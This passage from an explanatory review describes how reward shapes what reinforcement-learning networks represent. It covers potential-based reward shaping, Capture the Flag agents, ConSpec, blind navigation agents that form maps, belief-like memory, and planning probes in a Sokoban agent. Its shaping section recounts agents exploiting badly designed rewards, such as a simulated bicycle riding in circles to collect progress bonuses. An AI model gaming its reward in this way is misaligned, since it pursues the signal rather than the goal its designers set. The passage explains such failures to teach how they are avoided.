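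For comparison, Clay and colleagues trained two other networks on images from the same building. An autoencoder learned to compress each image and reconstruct it, and a classifier learned from labels to name the objects in it. The trained agent collected the images, a program labelled them, and people checked the labels (Clay, 2020, *Data from Neural Network Training in the Obstacle Tower Environment*). Neither the autoencoder nor the classifier acted, so neither influenced which image came next. The agent's activity was sparser than theirs, with only a few units active at a time, and it mainly represented information that mattered for choosing actions. *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs* (2021) also reports that supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning produce different representations.

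The follow-up replaced the game's rewards with a reward for curiosity. A second network predicted what the agent would see next and inferred which action it had just taken, and the agent's reward grew with that network's errors. Unfamiliar rooms are hard to predict, so this reward also favours going through doors. Across 8,400 images, an average of 8 of the agent's 256 units were active.

Clay and colleagues then tested how easily they could read six concepts from the units without training a probe: four kinds of door, keys and orbs. For each concept, they took five images that contained it and noted the ten pairs of units that were most often active together. A new image counted as containing the concept if enough of these pairs were active. This worked better on the agent than on the autoencoder for all six concepts, and overall about as well on the agent as on the classifier, which had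 learned from millions of labelled images. It worked poorly for keys and locked doors, which the agent had not learned to use well.

The comparison with the autoencoder is good evidence that acting for reward made doors easier to read from the network's units, since the two networks had the same layers and learned from the same kind of images. The test also suggests that the units represented the door in front of the agent and not an action, such as walking forward. Half of the test images showed other concepts, so the method also had to tell one kind of door from another, and an agent walks forward through most kinds of door.

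The study's remaining baseline was weak because it consisted of random patterns of ones and zeros unrelated to the images, whereas even an untrained network responds to the images it receives. Clay and colleagues also didn't change the activity of these units to test whether the agent would then miss a door.

### Paying an agent for progress

Obstacle Tower's 0.1 for an ordinary door is a small reward for progress towards the next floor. Researchers call the practice of adding such rewards reward shaping, and it can go wrong. For example, Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper with the same title, describes a bicycle that moves along a row of four positions, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for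 each move forward along the row.

The table compares three trips that start at the first position. A detour is a move one position forward and then back. The last column shows what happens if the designer also subtracts 3 for each move backward.

| Trip | Original reward | 3 added for moving forward | 3 also subtracted for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
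| One detour, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the bonus alone, the agent gets an extra 1 for every detour, so it does best by never reaching the goal. Adding the matching penalty makes the total reward for every trip exactly 9 higher than it was originally, so going straight to the goal is best again.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met this problem in a much more complicated simulation, where the agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward as it approached the goal and losing nothing as it rode away.

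Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one form of extra reward never causes this. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be anything at all. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the last column of the table, the discount factor γ is 1 and the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and 9 at the goal.

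To see why this is safe, consider a path through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to sₙ. With discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The γ²Φ(s₂) in the second bracket cancels against the third in the same way, and so on down the path. Only the two ends remain:

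γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the path never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. If the path does end, the designer can make the first term zero by giving every final situation a potential of 0. Either way, the agent's return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where it started. This change is the same for every policy, so the best policy and the differences in return between policies stay the same.

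The condition about final situations is easy to overlook. If an Obstacle Tower agent had a high potential near a door, and the designer let it keep that potential when its time ran out, the agent would get more reward than it should for waiting beside the door.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely alter the reward in more ways, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

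The extra reward has the same form as the temporal-difference error, with the potential in place of the critic's prediction. If Φ(s) equalled the value of s under the best policy, the total reward would average zero for the best action and less than zero for any worse one, so the agent could tell good actions from bad ones without looking beyond the next step. Designers don't know these values in advance, but they can estimate them. For a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They found that potentials based on distance or on subgoals could greatly reduce learning time.

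*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested this kind of shaping on a humanoid robot and found that learning was only marginally faster than with ordinary shaping. The main advantage was that results depended less on the size of the extra rewards.

### Capture the Flag: rewards chosen by winning

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents with extra rewards that don't have the form of the theorem. The agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each have a base with a flag. To score, a player carries the opponents' flag back to its own base, where its own flag must be safe. Tagging an opponent sends it back to its base and makes it drop any flag it is carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

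Each agent received images of 84 by 84 pixels and made 4,500 decisions per game, and the map changed each game. Jaderberg and colleagues first had the agent play against copies of itself with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but it learned nothing. Unlike random backgammon players, random players in Capture the Flag would probably draw nearly all their games and receive a reward of 0, because they almost never carry a flag home.

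They then trained an identical agent with Quake's own scoring system, which gives 6 points for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying a flag, and 1 for smaller achievements such as picking up the flag. This agent learned, but it stopped improving before it reached the level of strong human players. The two agents differed only in their rewards, so the extra rewards made learning possible.

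A better agent, called FTW ("For The Win"), used a table of internal rewards instead of fixed points. Each FTW agent had its own table, which covered 13 events such as picking up the flag, being tagged while carrying it, or an opponent capturing a flag. The researchers chose whether each event's reward started as positive or negative, and a program drew the initial sizes at random between 0.1 and 10. Reinforcement learning then changed the network's weights to increase the agent's total internal reward.

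A second, slower process used wins and losses to select among agents. Thirty agents trained in parallel, usually in games against others of similar skill. From time to time, the program compared two agents and used their past results to estimate which would win. If an agent was too weak, it received a copy of the stronger agent's network, internal rewards and training settings. Each copied reward had a 5% chance of growing or shrinking by 20%, and the agent then played at least 1,000 games before it could change again. Each agent played about 450,000 games in total.

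Like the theorem, this selection helps prevent added reward from teaching the wrong behavior. An agent that learned to collect internal reward without winning, such as by picking up the flag over and over, would lose games, and a copy of a better agent would replace it. This protection is weaker than the theorem's because it works only after an agent has learned the wrong behavior, and only if a better agent exists.

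Jaderberg and colleagues also tested several versions of the agent on a task called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. The table shows how many flags a team of two scored per match on new maps.

| Agent | Rewards | Training | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with shaping | Quake's points | Against itself | 9 |
| Population with shaping | Quake's points | Population of 30 | 14 |
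| FTW without two timescales | Learned | Population of 30 | 23 |
| FTW | Learned | Population of 30 | 37 |

The increase from 14 to 23 comes from replacing Quake's points with learned rewards. The last increase comes from giving the network one memory that updates at every step and another that updates more slowly. In full games, two FTW agents captured an average of 16 more flags than two human players.

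The learned rewards changed as the agents improved. Early in training, picking up the opponents' flag carried a large reward. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture doubled. Early on, agents often waited in the opponents' base for its flag to reappear. Midway through training, they often followed a teammate, but they later mostly stopped doing so. They defended their home base most often late in training, when the penalty for an opponent's capture was larger.

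### What the FTW agent represented

To find out what the network had learned about the game, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has the flag or whether it can see its teammate. They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 features. They then trained a linear probe for each feature on 4.5 million situations, and ran the same probes on an untrained network as a control.

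Features of the agent's own base became readable first, followed by the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Information about tagging and the teammate came later. This order fits the rewards, since picking up the flag earned a large reward early in training. It also fits the task, because a player who can't find the flag gains little from knowing where a teammate is.

The probes were particularly good at detecting past events. When detecting whether both flags were lying outside their bases, the probe scored 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for the self-play agent trained on Quake's points. This score is the chance that the probe rates a random situation with the feature above a random one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

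Some features ended up in single units, such as one that was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 games, a probe could already read this fact, but only by combining many units. By about 200,000 games, a single unit was enough. The researchers called a unit "distinctly selective" if a threshold on its activity alone correctly identified whether a situation was present on more than 97% of 450,000 steps. The FTW agent had four such units and the self-play agent had two. High accuracy is easier to reach when a situation is rare, because a unit that never responded would also be right most of the time.

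The screen also showed the status of the flags, so a unit for "teammate has the flag" could partly be responding to that display. Jaderberg and colleagues traced which pixels most affected a similar unit for "opponent has the flag". In the example they printed, the unit first depended on the opponent carrying the flag. After that opponent was tagged and the flag returned, it depended on the on-screen information. The unit therefore seems to combine several sources of evidence about the same fact, which makes it closer to a concept than an icon detector would be. But Jaderberg and colleagues didn't report switching any of these units off, so it isn't known how much the agent's play relied on them.

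Reward wasn't the only source of this knowledge, although Jaderberg and colleagues attribute it purely to training by reinforcement learning. All of their agents also learned to predict upcoming rewards from short sequences of images and to control how the pixels on the screen changed. Either side task could encourage a network to represent flags and players. The failure of the agent trained on wins and losses is more striking as a result, since it had the same side tasks and still learned nothing about how to play.

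The internal rewards may also have led the network to learn some of the concepts. Three of the 13 events are a teammate picking up, returning or capturing a flag. A feature for whether a teammate is carrying the flag helps a critic predict the reward for that teammate's capture. It would also help predict a win, so the experiment can't show which of these predictions led the network to learn it.

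### Rewarding the steps that separate success from failure

The FTW agents adjusted the size of the reward for each of the 13 events, but people had chosen the events. *Contrastive Retrospection* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes ConSpec, a method that finds the events to reward by comparing successful episodes with failed ones. It can be added to most reinforcement-learning agents.

ConSpec stores recent successes and recent failures in separate small memories, and 16 episodes are enough even in 3D environments. It also has up to 20 detectors, which Sun and colleagues call prototypes. Each detector is a list of numbers. A network turns every observation into a list of the same length, and the detector's score is the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

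Let mᵢ be the highest score that detector i reaches at any point in an episode. Training minimises the sum, over all the detectors, of

(average of |1 − mᵢ| over successes) + (average of |mᵢ| over failures)

plus a term that makes different detectors reach their peaks at different times. A detector therefore comes to respond to something that happens at least once in every success and as rarely as possible in failures. It doesn't matter when in the episode this happens, so a long delay before the reward does no harm.

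The agent then receives extra reward when a detector fires. In the simple version, the bonus is proportional to the detector's score at a peak, provided the score is above 0.6. Sun and colleagues also tested a version that uses the scores as a potential. If a detector's scores over four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, then, ignoring discounting and scaling, the simple version gives a bonus of 0.9 at the third step. The potential-based version gives 0.1, 0.7 and −0.6 as the score changes. The potential-based version satisfies the theorem's condition as long as the detectors stay fixed. Both versions worked well, but most of the published results use the simple one, which has no such guarantee.

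When success requires several steps, it is easier to identify them by looking back from successful episodes than by using each step to predict success. Suppose an agent must pick up four keys, and picks up each one half the time by chance. It succeeds in one episode in 16. An agent that already has the first key still succeeds only one time in eight, so having that key is a poor predictor of success. But every successful episode includes that key, compared with 7 out of 15 failed ones. The same is true of the other three keys, so ConSpec can learn a detector for each without first learning how they combine.

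Sun and colleagues tested this in a grid with two, three or four keys, separated by long periods in waiting rooms. Different detectors learned to respond to different keys. PPO, a standard method that trains an actor and a critic, solved the task when combined with ConSpec. Several other methods designed for long delays could handle one key but failed as the number of keys grew. ConSpec solved the four-key task even with only three detectors.

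In a 3D task called OrangeTree, an agent first chooses between two objects, one of them flat, like a box or a table. After a waiting room, it enters a room with an orange tree, where it can reach an orange only by standing on a flat object. PPO alone failed, but PPO with ConSpec came close to the maximum reward. One detector responded when the agent picked up a flat object, whatever its colour and whether it was a box or a table.

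This detector is a more general version of the bottleneck units in Anderson's Tower of Hanoi network. Those units marked a few particular positions, whereas this detector has to recognise "picked up something flat" across many different images. Sun and colleagues tested it on boxes and tables in black, a colour that had never appeared in training. The detector responded correctly, and the agent solved the task without further training. In a room with different wall and floor colours, the detector again worked immediately but the agent's policy needed up to 20 further updates, which suggests that a network can recognise the right step in a new setting before it can act on it.

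ConSpec also helped on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where PPO usually scores nothing. It learned to reach the first reward from as few as two successful episodes, probably because failures, which are plentiful, provide most of the contrast it learns from. It mainly requires that someone define success and that the agent succeed at least occasionally. Because the detectors learn from a separate comparison of successes and failures, they show what can be learned from a rare reward with the right method, but not which features a policy network would form from the reward alone.

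### The same best policy with different features

The theorem of Ng and colleagues is about the best policy. It doesn't guarantee that a network trained with the extra reward will contain the same features as one trained without it, and there is a good reason to expect differences. The cancellation works from any starting situation and for any policy, so if the original value of a situation is V(s), its value with shaping is

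V(s) − Φ(s)

This is what the critic has to learn to predict, and different predictions can need different features.

Suppose, for example, that a designer had given Anderson's pole balancer a potential close to the true values, high for an upright pole and low for one falling either way. The critic would have had to learn only the difference between the true values and the potential. That difference would be nearly the same in every state, so a critic without hidden units might have learned it. The best way to balance the pole would be the same, but the critic would not have needed the unit that Anderson found.

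A potential can also create a need for a useless feature. Suppose a designer gave every room with green walls in Obstacle Tower a potential of 1 and every other room 0. The best route to the next floor wouldn't change, because the agent would lose on leaving a green room whatever it gained by entering. But a critic would have to recognise green walls to predict the return correctly. In agents like Clay's, where the actor and the critic share their lower layers, this feature would be available to the actor too.

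Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard algorithms, an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial predictions are higher by the potential. When predictions are stored in a table with a separate entry for each situation, the starting point need not affect the final predictions. But a neural network's features depend on the course of its training, and a shaped agent also visits different places early on, so it learns from different images.

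There is little direct evidence of how large these effects are. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) trained an agent to drive a taxi on a small grid, using a potential learned from 19 supplied features. The feature with the largest weight was whether the passenger was in the taxi, a sensible subgoal. The simpler version of the method learned successfully in all ten runs, compared with eight of ten for the agent without shaping. But the weights belong to the separate formula that produces the potential, so they don't show what formed in the agent's hidden units.

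Comparing the FTW agent with the self-play agent in Capture the Flag doesn't isolate the effect of the added reward either, because the two also differed in their networks and in how they found opponents. In Patel and colleagues' version of Bossfight, agents trained with one life developed different weights from agents trained with four, but that change of reward also changed the task.

None of these studies trained two agents that differed only in a potential-based reward and then compared their hidden units. The closest comparison is in an appendix to *Fast Concept Mapping*. Clay and colleagues trained three agents with the same settings, one on the game's rewards, one on curiosity, and one on both, and measured how well their method could read concepts from each. They published the result only as a plot, without stating the numbers or discussing them. Curiosity isn't a potential-based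 reward, so the best policy may differ between the three agents.

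## Navigating without sight: maps and beliefs held in memory

An Obstacle Tower agent can often see the door it needs, but in some tasks the property that matters is never in the current input. A blind agent can't see the wall it bumped into a minute ago, and an animal waiting for food may be unable to sense whether any is coming. A network can represent such things only by building them from past inputs, so reward has to train what the network stores as well as what it does.

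### How reward changes what a network stores

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. At step k it computes

hₖ = u(hₖ₋₁, xₖ)

where xₖ is the current input and u is the same function, with the same weights, at every step. The network's predictions and actions depend on hₖ, so they can depend on any earlier input that left a trace there.

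Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks in a T-shaped maze. The agent observes only at the first step whether a treasure lies up or down from the junction at the far end of a corridor. Finding the treasure gives a reward of 4, bumping into a wall gives −0.1, and everything else gives 0.

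A simplified one-unit memory shows how the reward can affect what the network learns to store 50 steps earlier. Let hₖ = ahₖ₋₁ + bxₖ, where x₀ is 1 if the treasure is up and −1 if it is down, and all later inputs are 0. At the junction, h is a⁵⁰bx₀. Suppose the network's predicted return for turning up is 2 + 0.5h, and b is still close to zero. The prediction is then about 2, the average return when a guess is right half the time.

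If the agent turns up and finds the treasure, the error is 4 − 2 = 2. Backpropagation through time treats the 50 steps as 50 layers that share their weights, and carries the error back through all of them. The weight b changes in proportion to

2 × 0.5 × a⁵⁰ × x₀ = a⁵⁰

so the clue will leave a stronger trace next time. If the agent turns up when the treasure is down, the error is about −2 and x₀ is −1, so b rises again.

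The change is 0.61 if a is 0.99 but only 0.005 if a is 0.9. If a is above 1, the error grows at every step instead. Common recurrent networks, such as the LSTM and the GRU, therefore have gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each stored value to keep. With gates, a network can hold a clue almost unchanged for many steps. Even so, the LSTM struggled to reach the best return in a corridor of length 50, and both networks struggled at length 100.

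The critic's predictions usually shorten such delays, but they can't here, because the corridor is equally valuable whether the treasure is up or down. Only the error at the junction trains the network to store the clue.

Lambrechts and colleagues estimated how much information the hidden state contained about the positions of the agent and the treasure. The maximum for the shorter maze was 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. They also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. During training, the hidden state's information about these variables fell while its information about the maze rose. These opposite trends suggest that reward was selecting what the network stored, although the estimate includes information in forms the network's output couldn't use.

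### Blind agents in unfamiliar buildings

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM agents to cross 3D scans of real buildings without sight, hearing or touch. The agent receives the goal's position, its own position and heading relative to where it started, and a signal that it is close to the goal. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

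The reward was not sparse. Stopping at the goal gave 2.5, stopping anywhere else gave 0, and every other step gave

(reduction in distance to the goal, in metres) − 0.001

A step forward along the shortest route gives 0.249, a turn gives −0.001, and a step directly back along the route gives −0.251. This shaped reward is based on distance along the shortest walkable route, which goes around walls, so it carried information about the building's layout throughout training. The agent never received the reward as an input, and there was no reward in the test buildings. The experiment therefore shows that a network can form a map without training on maps. It does not show that a reward for success alone would be enough.

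After about 2 billion steps of training in 483 buildings, the agents reached the goal on 95.1% of trips in new buildings. Their path efficiency averaged 62.9%. This measure divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the agent's path, and counts failures as zero. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46%, even when the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall. An agent with a depth camera scored 83%.

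The blind agents spent most of their time following walls. They learned this strategy because of the variety of buildings they trained in as well as the reward. When Wijmans and colleagues trained agents with the same reward in a single building with fixed coordinates, the agents memorised the shortest routes and didn't follow walls. They succeeded on every trip in that building and on none in a new one.

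Agents without memory almost never reached the goal. To find out how far back the trained agents' memory went, the researchers rebuilt the hidden state at each step from only the most recent inputs. Performance kept improving until they included about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels about 89 metres. The 1,000-step figure is approximate because the agents had never trained with a shortened memory.

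Training used segments of 256 steps, so error signals could presumably propagate back no further than that. The longer memory probably arose because gates that preserve information for 256 steps can keep preserving it after that.

### Collisions, maps and borrowed memories

The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on the hidden state detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Using only 10 of the 3,072 hidden units, accuracy was still 96%. An agent could infer a collision when it tried to move forward and its position hardly changed. Wijmans and colleagues compared the probe with random guessing (50%), but not with an untrained network, which might also retain the last position for a step or two. They also didn't report switching these units off. The units are good candidates for a collision concept, but the evidence that training produced them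 is weaker than the evidence for the map.

The researchers tested whether the agent's memory held a map by training a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering only places within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. As a control, they led an untrained agent along the same paths and trained another network of this kind on its memory. They also tested agents with depth cameras, using different buildings, and reported a second score for these agents that weights open and blocked areas equally.

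| Agent | Score | Trained agent's memory | Untrained agent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Overlap | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Sighted | Overlap | 40.1% | 42.9% |
| Sighted | Balanced accuracy | 61.8% | 53.1% |

For the blind agents, training clearly made the layout easier to recover, though some of each plan still came from the decoder's general knowledge of buildings. When an agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often drew a parallel wall to make a corridor. For sighted agents, the two scores conflict. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that these agents have easier solutions available and so have less need to build a map.

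A further experiment tested whether the memory was useful for navigation. After an agent had reached its goal, the researchers copied its memory into a second blind agent, which they had trained separately to use such memories, and gave it the same starting point and goal. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, about 22 points higher than the first agent's. But second agents that received an empty memory, or the memory of an untrained agent led along the same path, scored only 13 points lower than the one with the first agent's memory. This smaller difference is a fairer measure of what the memory contributed.

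The copied memory helped just as much on the return trip, so it was not just a list of moves to repeat. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second went through places the first had never visited, for instance by crossing a room diagonally instead of following its sides. This shows that the memory contained usable information about the layout. The second agent had learned for itself how to read the memory, however, so the first may not have used that information in the same way.

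Part of the improvement came from information missing from the first agent's memory. The researchers used other decoders to estimate where an agent had been earlier in its trip. The average error for its position 100 steps earlier was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given memory from an unrelated trip. Errors were larger for excursions, in which the agent went out and looped back. In a sample of 216 trips, 62% contained at least one excursion, and the average excursion lasted 101 steps. The agents' memory was closer to a record of a useful route than to a complete map. The second agent skipped many of the excursions, partly because the memory it received contained so little about them.

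### Other agents that learn where they are

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, study a case closer to sparse reward. They describe their agent as trained only on sparse reward, although the training combined reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method. The agent moved through random mazes on a 10 by 10 grid and could see only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, it returned to the start with its hidden state intact, and its paths became shorter with repeated attempts.

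Jin and Jia looked for combinations of hidden units whose activity correlated with the shape of the agent's path. The strongest correlations were 0.8 to 0.9, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 in random networks. They then copied the activity associated with the best route into the agent's hidden state. The agent typically settled on a successful route after about 50 steps instead of 250, even when they randomised the rest of its hidden state. Randomising the copied part removed the benefit. This is strong evidence that the agent used this activity, but it may represent a route more than a map, because Jin and Jia compared it with paths and not with the mazes themselves.

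*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents develop consistent responses to location early in training, before they learn to take shortcuts, so an agent that knows where it is doesn't necessarily know a good route. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025), an agent developed units that each responded to a particular place, like place cells in mammals. Its memory, which passes inputs along a chain, outperformed an LSTM when only a few inputs were active at a time, but not when many were. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists efficient mapping among the main difficulties for robots that learn to navigate without an explicit map.

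### Tracking a reward that may not come

Besides a map of things that stay where they are, memory can track a situation that is uncertain and changes over time. The standard way to represent such a situation is a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state based on everything observed so far.

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto et al., 2023) simulates an experiment in which mice smell an odour and usually receive a drop of liquid as a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. On 10% of trials no reward comes, and nothing signals this. During the wait, the mouse is therefore in one of two hidden states: either a reward is coming or the trial is already over.

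Suppose there are 1,000 trials. After the odour, 900 will bring a reward and 100 will not, so the probability of a reward is 90%. With the timing that Hennig and colleagues used, about 527 of the 900 rewards arrive within 2 seconds. If nothing has arrived by then, the trial must be one of the 373 with a reward still to come or one of the 100 without. The updated probability is

373 / (373 + 100) = 0.79

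By 2.8 seconds every reward has arrived, so the probability is zero. The input is the same throughout the wait, but the correct prediction of reward keeps changing.

The researchers trained GRU networks on this task using the temporal-difference error. Every 0.2 seconds the networks received two numbers, one for the odour and one for the reward, and they learned to predict the return. They didn't choose actions. Their errors came to match those of a model that calculated the beliefs exactly. The errors also matched a pattern in the mice's dopamine activity, which was stronger for later rewards when some trials had none, and weaker for later rewards when every trial had one.

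The exact belief consists of 25 probabilities, because it also tracks the time elapsed in each state. A linear formula applied to the 50 hidden units reproduced 67% of the variation in these probabilities after training. It reproduced 41% before training, so even a random network retained much of the information.

Networks with only two hidden units predicted reward accurately, but the beliefs were much harder to read from them than from larger networks. The task didn't require a full belief, but networks came to represent one more completely when they had spare capacity.

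Untrained networks are a demanding baseline. Hennig and colleagues carefully chose the scale of the random weights and trained only the output. Some of these networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones, and the beliefs could be read from their activity too. This is possible because a random recurrent network responds to each odour with long-lasting, varied activity, from which a linear formula can extract many different signals.

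The trained networks differed from the random ones in how their activity changed over time. An exact belief returns to its resting state 15 steps after an odour if no reward comes, and the trained networks did roughly the same. The best random networks took about 200 steps. Every trained network also responded for longer to an odour than to a reward, as the exact belief does, while the random networks showed no such difference on average. These differences are better evidence of learning than the probe scores, although the researchers didn't alter the activity to test whether the predictions depended on it.

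Brains are also unlikely to learn by backpropagation through time, because it has to run backwards through stored activity. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* explores training a recurrent network as events happen, using random feedback connections.

### Mice and artificial agents on the same task

*Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compared units in artificial networks with neurons in mice. The mice used a joystick to move an object into a zone at the centre of a small arena, where they received a drop of water. Actor-critic agents did a simulated version of the task, with a reward of 1 in the zone and 0 elsewhere. The agents received the object's position and velocity as inputs, so unlike the blind agents, they did not need to infer where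 they were.

In both mice and agents, some cells were most active where the expected return was high (value cells), and others where the animal or agent tended to choose a particular direction (policy cells). Both types became more common with learning. In mice, they were most common in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps link sensation with movement. Across the mouse cortex, 17.4% of the neurons that responded to both position and velocity matched the policy, compared with 5.6% expected by chance. The result for value was much weaker, with 22.9% of position-sensitive neurons matching it, compared with 17.9% expected by chance.

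Activity also became sparser with learning in the agents and in some regions of the mouse cortex, including the parietal cortex. When the researchers gave a larger reward on one side of the zone, position-sensitive cells in both the agents and the mice became more concentrated on that side. A related study, *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex*, found that many cortical neurons also carry reward prediction errors added up over different lengths of time.

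Mice often moved the object to a particular corner before bringing it to the centre, partly because the joystick moved more easily in some directions, and many of their neurons responded to the area around that corner. Agents trained on the original reward showed no similar concentration of responses, but it appeared when Suhaimi and colleagues gave the agents an extra reward for passing through a corner. They suggest that mice assign their own value to this subgoal, but they didn't measure that value directly.

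The choice of agent also makes the match less surprising. The researchers tested 1,620 network designs and selected one for close comparison partly because it had many value cells, many policy cells and sparse activity, which were among the features they then compared with the mice. Across all the designs, though, agents with more value and policy cells tended to perform better.

Silencing value or policy cells made the agents perform worse, and the damage increased with the number silenced. The researchers didn't report silencing equal numbers of other cells for comparison. Suppressing the parietal cortex reduced the mice's success rate to 77% of normal, while suppressing either of two other regions had no significant effect. This shows that the parietal cortex matters for the task, but not that its value and policy cells were the important ones, because the suppression affected all kinds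 of cells there.

Suhaimi and colleagues caution that similar activity doesn't prove that brains and agents learn in the same way, because mice could have formed some of these features by learning to predict their sensations. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* supports a similar division between learning from prediction and learning from reward. Its experiments indicate that dopamine doesn't cause animals to update their beliefs about which option is currently more rewarding. In its proposed model, the cortex learns hidden states by predicting observations, and reward learning elsewhere in the brain attaches values and actions to them.

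## Sokoban and Crafter: learned plans and learned rules

The blind agents' memories held traces of places they had visited. A network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban stores moves it has not yet made, and researchers have changed its behaviour by editing the stored moves. Experiments in the survival game Crafter provide evidence about learned rules for when an object is useful. That evidence comes from a critic's predictions rather than its hidden units, so it reveals less about what is inside the network.

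### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so some mistakes are permanent. If the agent pushes a box into a corner, for example, the box can never leave it.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent receives a reward of 10 for completing the level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for every step. The −1 stops the agent from earning reward by moving the same box on and off a target. The reward is much sparser than the blind agents' distance reward, though less sparse than the result of a chess game. It can also mislead the agent, because pushing the nearest box onto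 a target earns 1 immediately even if that box then blocks the way to the others.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three recurrent layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, so its memory has the same layout as the puzzle. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The actor and the critic both use the result. Researchers call the agent "model-free" because it has no built-in component for predicting the next state of the board. It also has no built-in search like AlphaZero's. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

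### Reading a plan from the network

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the results. They suspected that this network would store a plan as a map, so they defined two properties for each square of the board:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will come next
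- whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction the next push will go

Each property can take five values: the four directions and "never". Neither property is visible on the board, and the researchers could label a square only after the agent had finished the level.

They trained linear probes to predict these properties from the 32 numbers a layer stores for a square, and other probes that used the 3 by 3 block of squares around it. As a baseline, they trained the same probes on the raw board. Because most squares are "never", they used the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The table shows the average F1 over the five values, where 1 is perfect.

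| Property | Probe's input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | One square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next approach | 3 by 3 block | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | One square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next box push | 3 by 3 block | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The larger block helped the probes on the raw board much more than it helped the probes on the network. The network therefore seems to store the plan for each square mostly at that square.

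The raw board is an easy baseline to beat, because the network's activations for one square also carry information from the rest of the board. The closest thing to an untrained-network control is a series of probes that Bush and colleagues trained after every million steps of early training. Most of the rise in probe scores came in the first 50 million steps. Part of that rise may have come because the agent's behaviour became more predictable, since a probe can't predict random moves.

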